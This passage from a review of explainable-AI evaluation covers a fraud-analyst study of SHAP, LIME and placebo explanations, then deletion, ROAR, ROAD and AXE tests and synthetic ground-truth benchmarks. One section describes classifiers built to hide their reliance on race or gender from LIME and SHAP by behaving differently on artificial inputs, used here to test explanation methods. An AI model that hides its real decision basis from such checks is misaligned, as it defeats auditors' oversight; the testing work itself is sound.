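Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the model, the explainers and the six-line display, but brought the experiment closer to the analysts' normal work. Their sample contained 15% fraud, the rate among reviewed orders. They suspected that analysts who expect little fraud would do badly on a sample that is half fraudulent. The original study's figures fit this suspicion, since the analysts who saw only the details and score declined 22% of the orders.

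Analysts could now escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague would decide correctly, and added ten minutes to the decision time. They raised the sample to 500 orders in every arm. They also asked the same questions about confidence and quality of information in every arm. The original questionnaire covered only the explanations, so it had no baseline. Two new arms showed placebo explanations, which look real but have random or irrelevant content.

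They also changed the measure of success. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but a merchant loses far more by approving a fraudulent $1,000 order than by declining a legitimate $20 one. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that mistakes cost the merchant. With the weights the researchers chose, it comes to

regret = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of legitimate orders declined) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders)

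The divisor is the most the merchant could earn. Each legitimate order brings in its own value plus, on average, three times that value in future purchases. A missed fraud costs three times the order's value, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud. Wrongly declining an order costs 0.8 times its value. The customer has a 50% chance of paying another way, so the expected loss on the sale is 0.5 times the order's value, and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases adds 0.3 times.

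Suppose ten orders are worth $100 each and one is fraudulent. A careless analyst who approves all ten is right nine times and loses $300 out of a possible $3,600, a regret of 8.3%. A cautious analyst who stops the fraud but also declines two legitimate orders is right only eight times but loses $160, so this analyst has lower accuracy but a better regret of 4.4%. In the follow-up, approving every order would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm.

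The researchers set the weights after the experiment, partly on the analysts' advice. That could have let them bias the result, so they also tried many other combinations of weights, with a missed fraud costing from one to six times the order's value. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between arms.

### No explainer improved the analysts' decisions

| Information shown | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Mean time |
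|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

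The score alone made the analysts 28 seconds faster and more accurate (p = .03), though it didn't significantly change regret. Adding an explainer made no significant difference to regret or accuracy, but TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds (p = .01) and TreeInterpreter by about 14 seconds (p = .03). LIME's extra 6 seconds were not significant.

The mean times appear to include the ten minutes added for each escalation, so escalations account for some of the slowdown. With TreeSHAP, the analysts escalated about five more orders out of 500 than with the score alone, which adds 6 of the 16 extra seconds per order. Without the added minutes, the averages would be roughly 38 seconds with the score alone, 42 with LIME, 48 or 49 with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and random features, and 53 with irrelevant features. By these estimates, the analysts spent at least as long on orders with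 meaningless explanations as on orders with genuine ones.

LIME had the highest accuracy of any arm and also the highest regret, although neither difference was significant. Analysts who saw its explanations declined few legitimate orders but missed more fraud than they did with the score alone. A researcher who measured only accuracy could therefore have recommended the explainer with the highest estimated cost to the merchant.

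Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the contrast with the original experiment to its design, but the new measure can't be the whole reason. The average of the share of frauds caught and the share of legitimate orders approved is what accuracy would have been on a sample that was half fraudulent. That average is about 69% with the score alone and 64 or 65% with each explainer. Accuracy is therefore still highest with the score alone, whereas in the original experiment it was lowest. Either the analysts behaved differently this time or chance produced one of the two patterns. Because the researchers changed the fraud rate, the available responses and the sample together, the two studies can't show which change mattered.

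One possible reason the explanations didn't help is that the analysts already look for the same warning signs as the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines how much an explanation adds to the information a person already uses. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but barely helped them classify sentiment, where the explanations added little to what people could already tell. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then selecting the explanations that would add the most.

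### Confidence without better performance

In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for LIME and TreeInterpreter were significant. The analysts also rated the available information higher when it included a genuine explanation. Yet their decisions did not improve, and they did not escalate fewer orders, although greater certainty might have led them to.

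A merchant who chose an explainer by these ratings would have picked LIME, which had the highest regret. The ratings were also unstable, since the same three analysts had rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly in the original experiment.

Some researchers still rely on ratings. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, asked 20 people to produce and interpret explanations in a machine-learning tool, and concluded that explanations improved confidence and made the system seem more predictable. They measured whether participants completed the steps, how satisfied participants were and how much they trusted the system. All 20 participants saw explanations, so the study can't show that explanations raised anyone's confidence. It also did not test whether people made better decisions.

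### What the placebo explanations add

Any extra text on a screen might make people slow down and think. A placebo arm tests for this by supplying text without the useful content. In one of their placebo arms, Amarasinghe and colleagues listed features picked at random from the larger set. In the other, they listed facts such as the seconds on the order's timestamp or whether the amount included the digit 4, and coloured them red or green at random.

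The analysts' regret and accuracy were similar with placebo and genuine explanations. Placebo arms can test whether a gain over the score alone comes from the explanations' content, but the explainers produced no such gain, so the placebos are most informative about confidence. The analysts were less confident with placebos than with genuine explanations. They also rated the information in the placebo arms as worse than in the arm with only order details, even though the placebo arms included those details and the score. They evidently noticed that the placebo content was poor, so their extra confidence with genuine explanations was at least partly a response to content.

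Other researchers have found placebos more persuasive. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than no explanation, so a control group without explanations makes explainers look better than they are. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few studies include placebos, and describes one in which placebos strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. Professional fraud analysts can probably tell at once that the seconds on a timestamp are useless, so a more convincing placebo might have affected them more.

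Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models as stand-ins for human readers. In one test, the language models judged the size of errors in forecasts of a household's electricity use. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP values and figures on the forecasting model's past performance, and 39.2% when they also had a written account of the same material. Across five experiments, written explanations never improved accuracy. They did raise confidence, which the researchers attributed to the presence of text rather than its content, based on a placebo control. Human readers may react differently.

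Researchers can also use a placebo to check whether explanations simply hold people's attention. The image experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* included a group who saw heatmaps marking visually striking parts of a picture, regardless of which parts the classifier had used. Each participant worked in only one condition, so nobody could carry habits over from another.

### Three analysts and a fixed order of arms

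Amarasinghe and colleagues randomly assigned orders to seven arms and had all three analysts work in every arm. They had too few analysts to give each arm its own group. Even with three arms and one analyst in each, a difference between explainers might only have been a difference between two analysts. Random assignment makes the orders comparable across arms, and a slow analyst slows every arm. A regression that allowed for differences between the analysts gave nearly the same delays, 15.9 seconds for TreeSHAP and 14.2 for TreeInterpreter.

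Randomising by order doesn't show how other analysts would respond, however many orders the study includes. This matters less for this merchant, because the study included all three analysts available for the job. Another company would have more reason to doubt that the result applies to its own staff.

The arms also took place at different times. The analysts started with order details only, then got the score, and then went through the explanation arms in sequence, with TreeSHAP first and the placebos last. If practice took two seconds off each successive arm and the explainers had no effect, an explainer in the fifth arm would still look four seconds faster than one in the third. Practice could cancel out of a comparison between methods in Hase and Bansal's experiment, where every method had the same two rounds, but it can't here because each explainer has its own place in the sequence.

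Practice should make people faster, so it doesn't easily explain why the analysts were slower with TreeSHAP than in the earlier arm with only the score. But practice could explain part of TreeSHAP's apparent disadvantage against LIME. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

The standard remedy is counterbalancing, or varying the order so that each arm appears equally often in each position. One analyst could see TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME, another TreeInterpreter, LIME and TreeSHAP, and the third LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. For seven arms, the researchers could have divided the work into short blocks and shuffled them separately for each analyst, with some score-only blocks near the end. Counterbalancing doesn't prevent all carryover, because an analyst who learns from LIME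 that a field matters may keep checking it in a later block that has no explanations.

The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, whereas at work they regularly hear about their mistakes. With feedback, they might have learned when to follow an explanation. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another described reading and double-checking them. Some of this checking may have been more thorough than it would be at work, which would exaggerate the slowdown. The researchers propose that future studies give analysts a training period and a performance review in each arm before measuring anything.

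### What a null result can rule out

As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, so the result should be reported with a confidence interval. The analysts caught 49.3% of frauds with the score alone and 38.4% with TreeSHAP. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of roughly 27 percentage points with TreeSHAP to a gain of 5. The experiment can't rule out that TreeSHAP made the analysts much worse at catching fraud.

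To show that an explainer makes no practical difference, researchers have to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, such as one percentage point of regret, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that range. Amarasinghe and colleagues chart an interval for each arm's regret but don't report one for the difference between arms. They calculate statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size, only for decision time. They say they left out regret because it showed no significant differences, but when a study finds no significant difference, readers need to know what size of effect it could have detected.

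Lukassen and colleagues treated any change in accuracy of less than about five percentage points as negligible, and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small before concluding there was no effect. The probability was 34.8% when they compared the full package of SHAP values, performance figures and written explanation with the forecast and its inputs alone. Their data show no clear benefit on that task, but don't establish that the benefit is negligible.

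### What larger collections of studies find

Pooling many experiments narrows the uncertainty. Haag (2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who had an AI system's prediction with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people who had the prediction alone, in a comparison that covered 7,706 participants. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a gain of about one point.

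Even this average gain may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations based on feature attributions, on examples and on hypothetical changes to the input. Some tasks and displays produced gains larger than the average, and others produced losses.

The meta-analysis covers only accuracy on classification tasks, so it would not show a slowdown like the one in the fraud experiment. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked under several conditions, because of learning and carryover, and neither fraud study would qualify for inclusion. At least two studies had arms with random explanations, which Haag left out to keep the studies comparable. The gain of 0.09 therefore includes any gain people would have made from an explanation with no useful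 content.

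## Deleting the inputs an explanation marks as important

Automated tests check an explanation against the model without involving readers. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the tests in 362 publications into 41 groups and found no agreed standard.

One of the most popular is the deletion test. If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs behind an output, then removing those inputs should change the output quickly. The test has four steps:

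1. The explainer ranks the input's features from most to least important.
2. The researcher replaces the top feature with a neutral value, called the baseline, and records the model's new output.
3. The researcher does the same with the second feature, then the third, until every feature has its baseline value.
4. The score is the average of the outputs. A faster fall gives a lower average, which counts as a better explanation.

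The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the features in order of importance, so a higher average is better.

Researchers use these tests mostly on image classifiers, where the features are pixels, but also on language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and measures how often the model's answer changes.

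### A three-feature example

Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the input is (1, 1, 1), so the output is 6. Explainer A ranks the features x₁, x₂, x₃ from most to least important, and explainer B ranks them in the reverse order. The table shows the deletion test with two baselines.

| Baseline | Explainer | Output after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 features | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | A | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 |
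| (0, 0, 0) | B | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 3.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | A | 6, 6, 4, 3 | 4.75 |
| (1, 0, 0) | B | 6, 5, 3, 3 | 4.25 |

A wins with the first baseline and B wins with the second, although the model and both explanations stayed the same.

Replacing feature i, which has weight wᵢ, with its baseline value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). With a baseline of zeros, the three drops are 3, 2 and 1, which matches A's order. With a baseline of (1, 0, 0), they are 0, 2 and 1. The first feature already has its baseline value, so A's first deletion doesn't change the output. B's ranking isn't ideal either, since the order 2, 3, 1 would have scored 4.

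Neither baseline is wrong. If x₁ records whether a loan applicant has a job, then having one matters a great deal when the comparison is with an unemployed applicant, but not at all when it is with a typical applicant who also has one.

Many explainers have their own baseline, such as the average applicant in the SHAP example. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that using a different baseline to remove features can bias the result. But if researchers use each explainer's own baseline, the scores come from different tests and are hard to compare.

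### How baselines change the ranking of real explainers

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explainers, using over 2,000 images and one fixed image classifier, a ResNet50 network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They varied only the baseline. Some baselines added random noise, some filled the removed pixels with a single value, and others blurred or shuffled parts of the image. The ranking of the explainers changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline. The same happened with a second type of network.

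Picard and colleagues also analysed linear models like the one above. With a baseline of zeros, the effect of removing a feature is its weight times its value, so explainers that multiply the two, such as Integrated Gradients, score best. If the researcher instead adds noise to a feature, the average effect depends only on its weight. Picard and colleagues conclude that the best scores then go to Saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, and SmoothGrad, which averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the input.

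That second result seems to contain a slip. The noise they specify lies between 0 and 1, so it raises each feature by 0.5 on average. In the three-feature example, A's order would give average outputs of 6, 7.5, 8.5 and 9, and B's would give 6, 6.5, 7.5 and 9. B has the lower mean, although A ranks the features by weight, as Saliency would. The result would hold if the noise lowered the features instead. Either way, the best ranking depends on the baseline, which is their main claim.

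A test can also favour explainers that resemble it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that Value Zeroing, which scores a feature by the effect of setting it to zero, should in theory rank first when the test measures changes in probability. Rawal and colleagues make the same argument about a wide class of measures. A researcher can write down the explainer that optimises each one, and with one common choice of settings that explainer is LIME. Ranking first on such a test may show only that the explainer and the test use the same definition of importance.

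### Tuning the settings to favour one method

The baseline is one of several settings that researchers choose. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström varied three of them: how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the explainer's numbers first. They took the options for each setting from published studies, which gave 18 combinations per dataset, and searched for the combination that most favoured a chosen explainer over the other two.

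The competing methods were Saliency, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network's layers to the pixels. On images of handwritten digits, blurring the deleted pixels instead of replacing them with random noise changed which method had the best (lowest) score.

| Explainer | Replacement with noise | Replacement with blurring |
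|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three explainers win on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of medical images. On ImageNet, Saliency won every reported comparison, but they could still cut its lead over KernelSHAP from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

One proposal is to rank the explainers under every combination of settings and average the ranks. This makes it harder to select a flattering result, but it takes a lot of computing, and researchers still have to decide which settings to include. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP and KernelSHAP were almost tied, at 0.29 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is best, and Saliency scored 0.41. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so even the averages give little reason to choose between LRP and KernelSHAP. Researchers could also publish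 their choice of settings before running the test, which would at least prevent them from choosing after seeing the results.

### Inputs the model has never seen

A photograph with grey holes where pixels were deleted is unlike anything in a classifier's training data. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. If the output falls after deletion, the missing pixels may have been important, or the holes themselves may have disrupted the prediction.

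Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this confound can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, but the original network could not use it.

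The confound matters more because it probably doesn't affect every explainer equally. One explainer may mark a compact block of pixels for deletion while another marks pixels scattered across the image, and one pattern of deletion may disrupt the model more than the other.

Insertion tests rely more on out-of-distribution images than deletion tests do, because they start from an entirely artificial image. Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave more stable rankings than deletion on their ResNet50. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The stability of the insertion rankings may therefore reflect how quickly each explainer restores a recognisable picture.

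More realistic replacements can put back the information that the deletion was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that relied on snow to tell huskies from wolves. If an image generator fills in the deleted snow, it will probably paint more snow, which the classifier can still use. Among the existing baselines they tested, those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data.

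Their own baseline, an image optimised to bring the activity entering the network's last layer close to zero, balances the two aims better. Researchers can use the same image for every explainer of a given model, but it is still one baseline among many, and a better balance doesn't prove that the resulting ranking is correct.

### Retraining on the altered images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which many later studies adopted. They used an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks are trained on images with replaced pixels, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information. The explainer whose removals cause the largest drop is rated best. Training is partly random, so they averaged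 the results of five networks for each condition.

The study included two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges in the picture. If an explanation method does no better than these controls, the test provides no evidence that the method has found the pixels that matter for the model's predictions.

On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy estimates, was no better. But two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the estimates before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues couldn't explain why these small changes made such a difference. Without retraining, the three basic methods had appeared to work, because accuracy fell quickly when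 the pixels they ranked highest were removed.

### The objection that retraining replaces the model

ROAR trains a new network for each explanation method it compares, so it does not hold the model fixed. To compare methods A and B, it trains one network on images missing A's top-ranked pixels and another on images missing B's, then compares the two networks' accuracy. It uses the original model only to produce the rankings.

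Suppose a bank's records contain each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and the original model uses only the one from the form. An accurate explainer ranks the form's figure first and the tax return's last. After the form's figure is deleted, a retrained model can use the tax return's instead and lose no accuracy, so the explainer gets no credit for its correct ranking. A random ranking will often delete both figures early, which lowers accuracy more, so the random control can score higher than an accurate explainer.

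Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model, but note that it has the same architecture. If accuracy drops, they argue, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't, other inputs may carry the same information, and testing at several levels of removal should show a sharp fall once the last copy is gone. This is a reasonable defence of ROAR's positive results but a weaker one of its negative results, because the fall may come so late that an accurate explainer still gets a poor score.

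Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data shows the difficulty. They created 16 features, four of which carried a signal about the class, and tested what they considered the worst possible ranking, which put the other twelve first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were deleted. With retraining (ROAR), it stayed level until those twelve were gone. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary.

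However, all 16 features also contained a shared random disturbance about ten times as strong as the signal. The best linear formula would normally use the twelve signal-free features to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore probably did rely on those twelve features, and the deletion test correctly showed a loss. A retrained model could cancel the disturbance using only the four remaining features. ROAR therefore measured what information the data still contained, not what the original model used.

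Cai and colleagues identify another reason why good explainers can fail ROAR. Explainers give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and ROAR removes those pixels last. In one of their examples, a photograph of a kite, some pixels on the kite had negative scores. Those pixels stayed in the picture, so a retrained network could learn to recognise the kite from them.

Their alternative keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. It then retrains only the network's final layer, using 10% of the training images, so most of the explained model remains fixed. In their experiments on three small datasets, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and plain gradients all did worse than random under ROAR with 90% of pixels removed. When the researchers kept the top pixels instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time.

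Cai and colleagues see this as support for the new test, since theory had led them to expect Integrated Gradients to rank first. But if researchers accept a test because it ranks the expected method first, that ranking isn't independent evidence for the method. Integrated Gradients later did little better than random on another type of network, SwinT. Cai and colleagues suggest two weaknesses of Integrated Gradients that could be responsible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a fault in the test.

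### When the shape of the holes gives away the answer

Retraining creates another confound. Suppose a classifier reports whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The retrained network can still classify every picture correctly from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good explainer gets a bad score.

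Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this leak with an equation from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of removed pixels), and x′ the altered image. I stands for mutual information, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

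The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask adds about the class once the altered image is known. If every removed pixel is the same grey, the image shows exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the second.

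In practice, the masks leaked a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. Random masks contain no information about the class, so leakage may partly explain why several explainers did worse than random under ROAR.

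Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the deleted pixels hard to detect. It fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averaging.

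Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. With a single fill colour, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With ROAD's filling, plus retraining, the correlation was 0.61. The filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, because rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. The test then uses the original model again, so the objection to ROAR no longer applies.

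Two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD. The husky problem could also recur, because filling a small gap in a snowy background with the average of its neighbours produces more snow.

### Scoring explanations without altering any inputs

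Rawal and colleagues' method, AXE, uses no artificial inputs. It tests whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output from other real cases.

Suppose an explanation ranks missed payments as the most important feature for a loan applicant. AXE searches the bank's records for, say, the five applicants whose number of missed payments is closest to this applicant's, ignoring everything else about them. If the model declined most of them, AXE predicts that it declined this applicant too. The explainer's score is the share of applicants for whom this prediction matches the model's output. The researcher can use the top two or three features instead of one, or average the score over every possible number of top features.

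Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles:

- **Local contextualisation:** the right explanation can differ from one input to another, so a test shouldn't compare every explanation with a single fixed answer.
- **Model relativism:** the right explanation can differ from one model to another, so a test shouldn't reward the same explanation whatever the model does.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score for an explanation of a real input shouldn't depend on how the model treats unrealistic ones.

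Rawal and colleagues say that tests that alter the inputs meet the first two principles but fail the third. To show why the third matters, they used models designed to deceive explainers. These models decide by race or gender on real records but switch to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so race and gender look unimportant in the explanation. The researchers then wrote explanations by hand, some naming race or gender as most important and others naming the harmless feature, and checked which scored better.

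AXE ranked the correct explanation higher in all ten comparisons. A measure based on altering the important features failed to do so in three, and one based on altering the unimportant features failed in seven. For a credit model built to fool LIME, AXE gave a score of 1.00 to explanations that marked gender as important and 0.68 to those that marked the harmless feature.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies the principles to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well. A bank might have ten loan models with the same accuracy and want to avoid any that rely on ethnicity. Under model relativism, a good test should favour different explanations for models that reach similar outputs in different ways. Under on-manifold evaluation, it should favour the same explanation for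 models that differ only on unrealistic inputs. The deceptive models are an example of the second case. The paper presents the same ten comparisons as evidence.

### Prediction is not the same as use

AXE gives high scores to explanations whose top features predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses those features. Suppose a loan model relies only on postcode, and every postcode in the bank's records has a single type of housing. An explanation that marks housing type as important could then score as well as one that marks postcode. In the experiment by Rawal and colleagues with models trained on crime data, explanations that marked neither race nor the planted harmless features as important scored 0.78 or 0.79, although race determined the models' predictions. The correct explanations scored at least 0.95, so AXE ranked them higher, but such a gap isn't guaranteed when features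 are more closely related.

This also limits what AXE can do with equally accurate models, because AXE uses only the dataset, the model's outputs and the explanations. If two models give the same output for every applicant in the records, an explanation gets the same AXE score for both, even if one model uses ethnicity and the other uses income. AXE can't meet the principle of model relativism in that case, when a bank choosing between the models would most need it.

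AXE also ignores whether a feature counted for or against the output, because it selects features only by the size of their scores. For the diabetes patient whose body mass index received opposite signs from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, AXE gave SHAP 1.0 and Integrated Gradients 0.8. These scores reflect which features each method ranked highest, so they don't show which method had the direction right.

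If two features always match in the data, only inputs in which they differ can show which one a model relies on. Such inputs are unrealistic by the standard of that dataset, so the on-manifold principle excludes them. Deletion tests use them, but the model's output may then change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the model relies on the deleted feature. Whether this risk is worse than being unable to tell the two features apart depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. An auditor reviewing past loans may care only about real applicants, but a bank about to lend in a new region needs to know which feature the model will use when the two no longer match.

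## Models whose true rule is known in advance

Researchers using deletion tests or AXE have to infer which features a model relies on. If they design the model, or the data it learns from, they can know the right explanation beforehand and measure how far each explainer's output is from it.

In the deletion example, where f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the correct credits with a baseline of zeros are 3, 2 and 1. An explainer that returns 2.5, 2.2 and 1.3 has a mean squared error of (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ÷ 3, or about 0.13. If two other explainers have errors of 5 and 8, researchers can tell that both are poor and that the second is worse.

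A known answer can also help researchers find software bugs. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, each to test one kind of behaviour. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the prediction and their correct credit is zero. DeepLIFT, an explainer that passes differences from a baseline back through the network, gave them a mean squared credit of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step to the wrong outputs. When they fixed this, the error fell to zero. A study that only ranked the explainers would probably have placed DeepLIFT last without finding the bug.

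### Truth about the world and truth about the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) separates two kinds of known answer: the features that determine the true label and the features that influence the model's prediction. The second is the right standard for explainers, so an explanation of the husky classifier that relied on snow should identify the snow.

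The rule that determines the labels can differ greatly from the rule a model learns. Lee and colleagues trained image classifiers to recognise objects on textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the other, certain objects tended to appear on certain backgrounds. Integrated Gradients assigned 95% of its credit to the object for a network trained on the first dataset, but only 53% for one trained on the second. The second network probably used the background as a shortcut, in which case the correct explanation includes the background. Because the object determines the label in both datasets, scoring the explanations against the labelling rule would make Integrated Gradients look much worse on the second network.

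Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that a poor score may come from the explainer or from the model. This problem can affect benchmarks that take the correct answer from the data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, compares explainers on the same trained network but calculates the correct credits from the formula that generated the labels. It scores only the inputs that the network classified correctly, about 840 to 920 out of 1,000 depending on the dataset. This removes the clearest mismatches between the network and the formula, but the network can still reach the right label in a different way.

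One remedy is to make the two truths match. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places simple shapes on crowded backgrounds, where it is reasonable to assume that a classifier uses the shape. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaces the neural network with a formula that returns the share of an object's pixels present in the image. This makes the right answer certain, but explainers that use a neural network's internal layers can't be tested this way.

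### Planting a shortcut and checking that the model learned it

Researchers can also plant a shortcut for a model to learn. In an early example, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When tested on skies and forests with no animals, the classifier sorted 97% of them according to the planted association, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. Researchers have since extended this method to language models.

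Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used several shortcuts, including a hospital tag added to X-rays. They measured a model's reliance on the tag by adding it to images the model had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the tag. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for any of the shortcuts.

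The normal models served as a control. On a dog-breed task, the researchers compared each explainer's heatmap with one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. Plain gradients scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model, which didn't. They highlighted the tag in both cases, so a test that used only the first model would have made them look reliable.

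In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for the spurious model.

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |
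| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts the user has chosen, so it is little help with a shortcut that nobody suspects. In the 2020 study, with 54 participants, the heatmaps marked the planted backgrounds, but people judged the models mainly by their predictions.

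### Measuring the answer from the trained model

The September 2026 framework from Miró-Nicolau and colleagues does not assume that a model has learned the intended rule. It builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds in which each class has its own combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts. To find how much part j matters to a trained model, the researchers remove it and record the change in output:

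gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble images the model was trained on. This avoids a major weakness of ordinary deletion tests. The classifier also doesn't have to be accurate, because the answer describes what it does, including its mistakes.

The researchers trained one model on each of three datasets. The first contains black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second turns each silhouette's outline into a sequence of distances from its centre. The third is a table with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label is positive when

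0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

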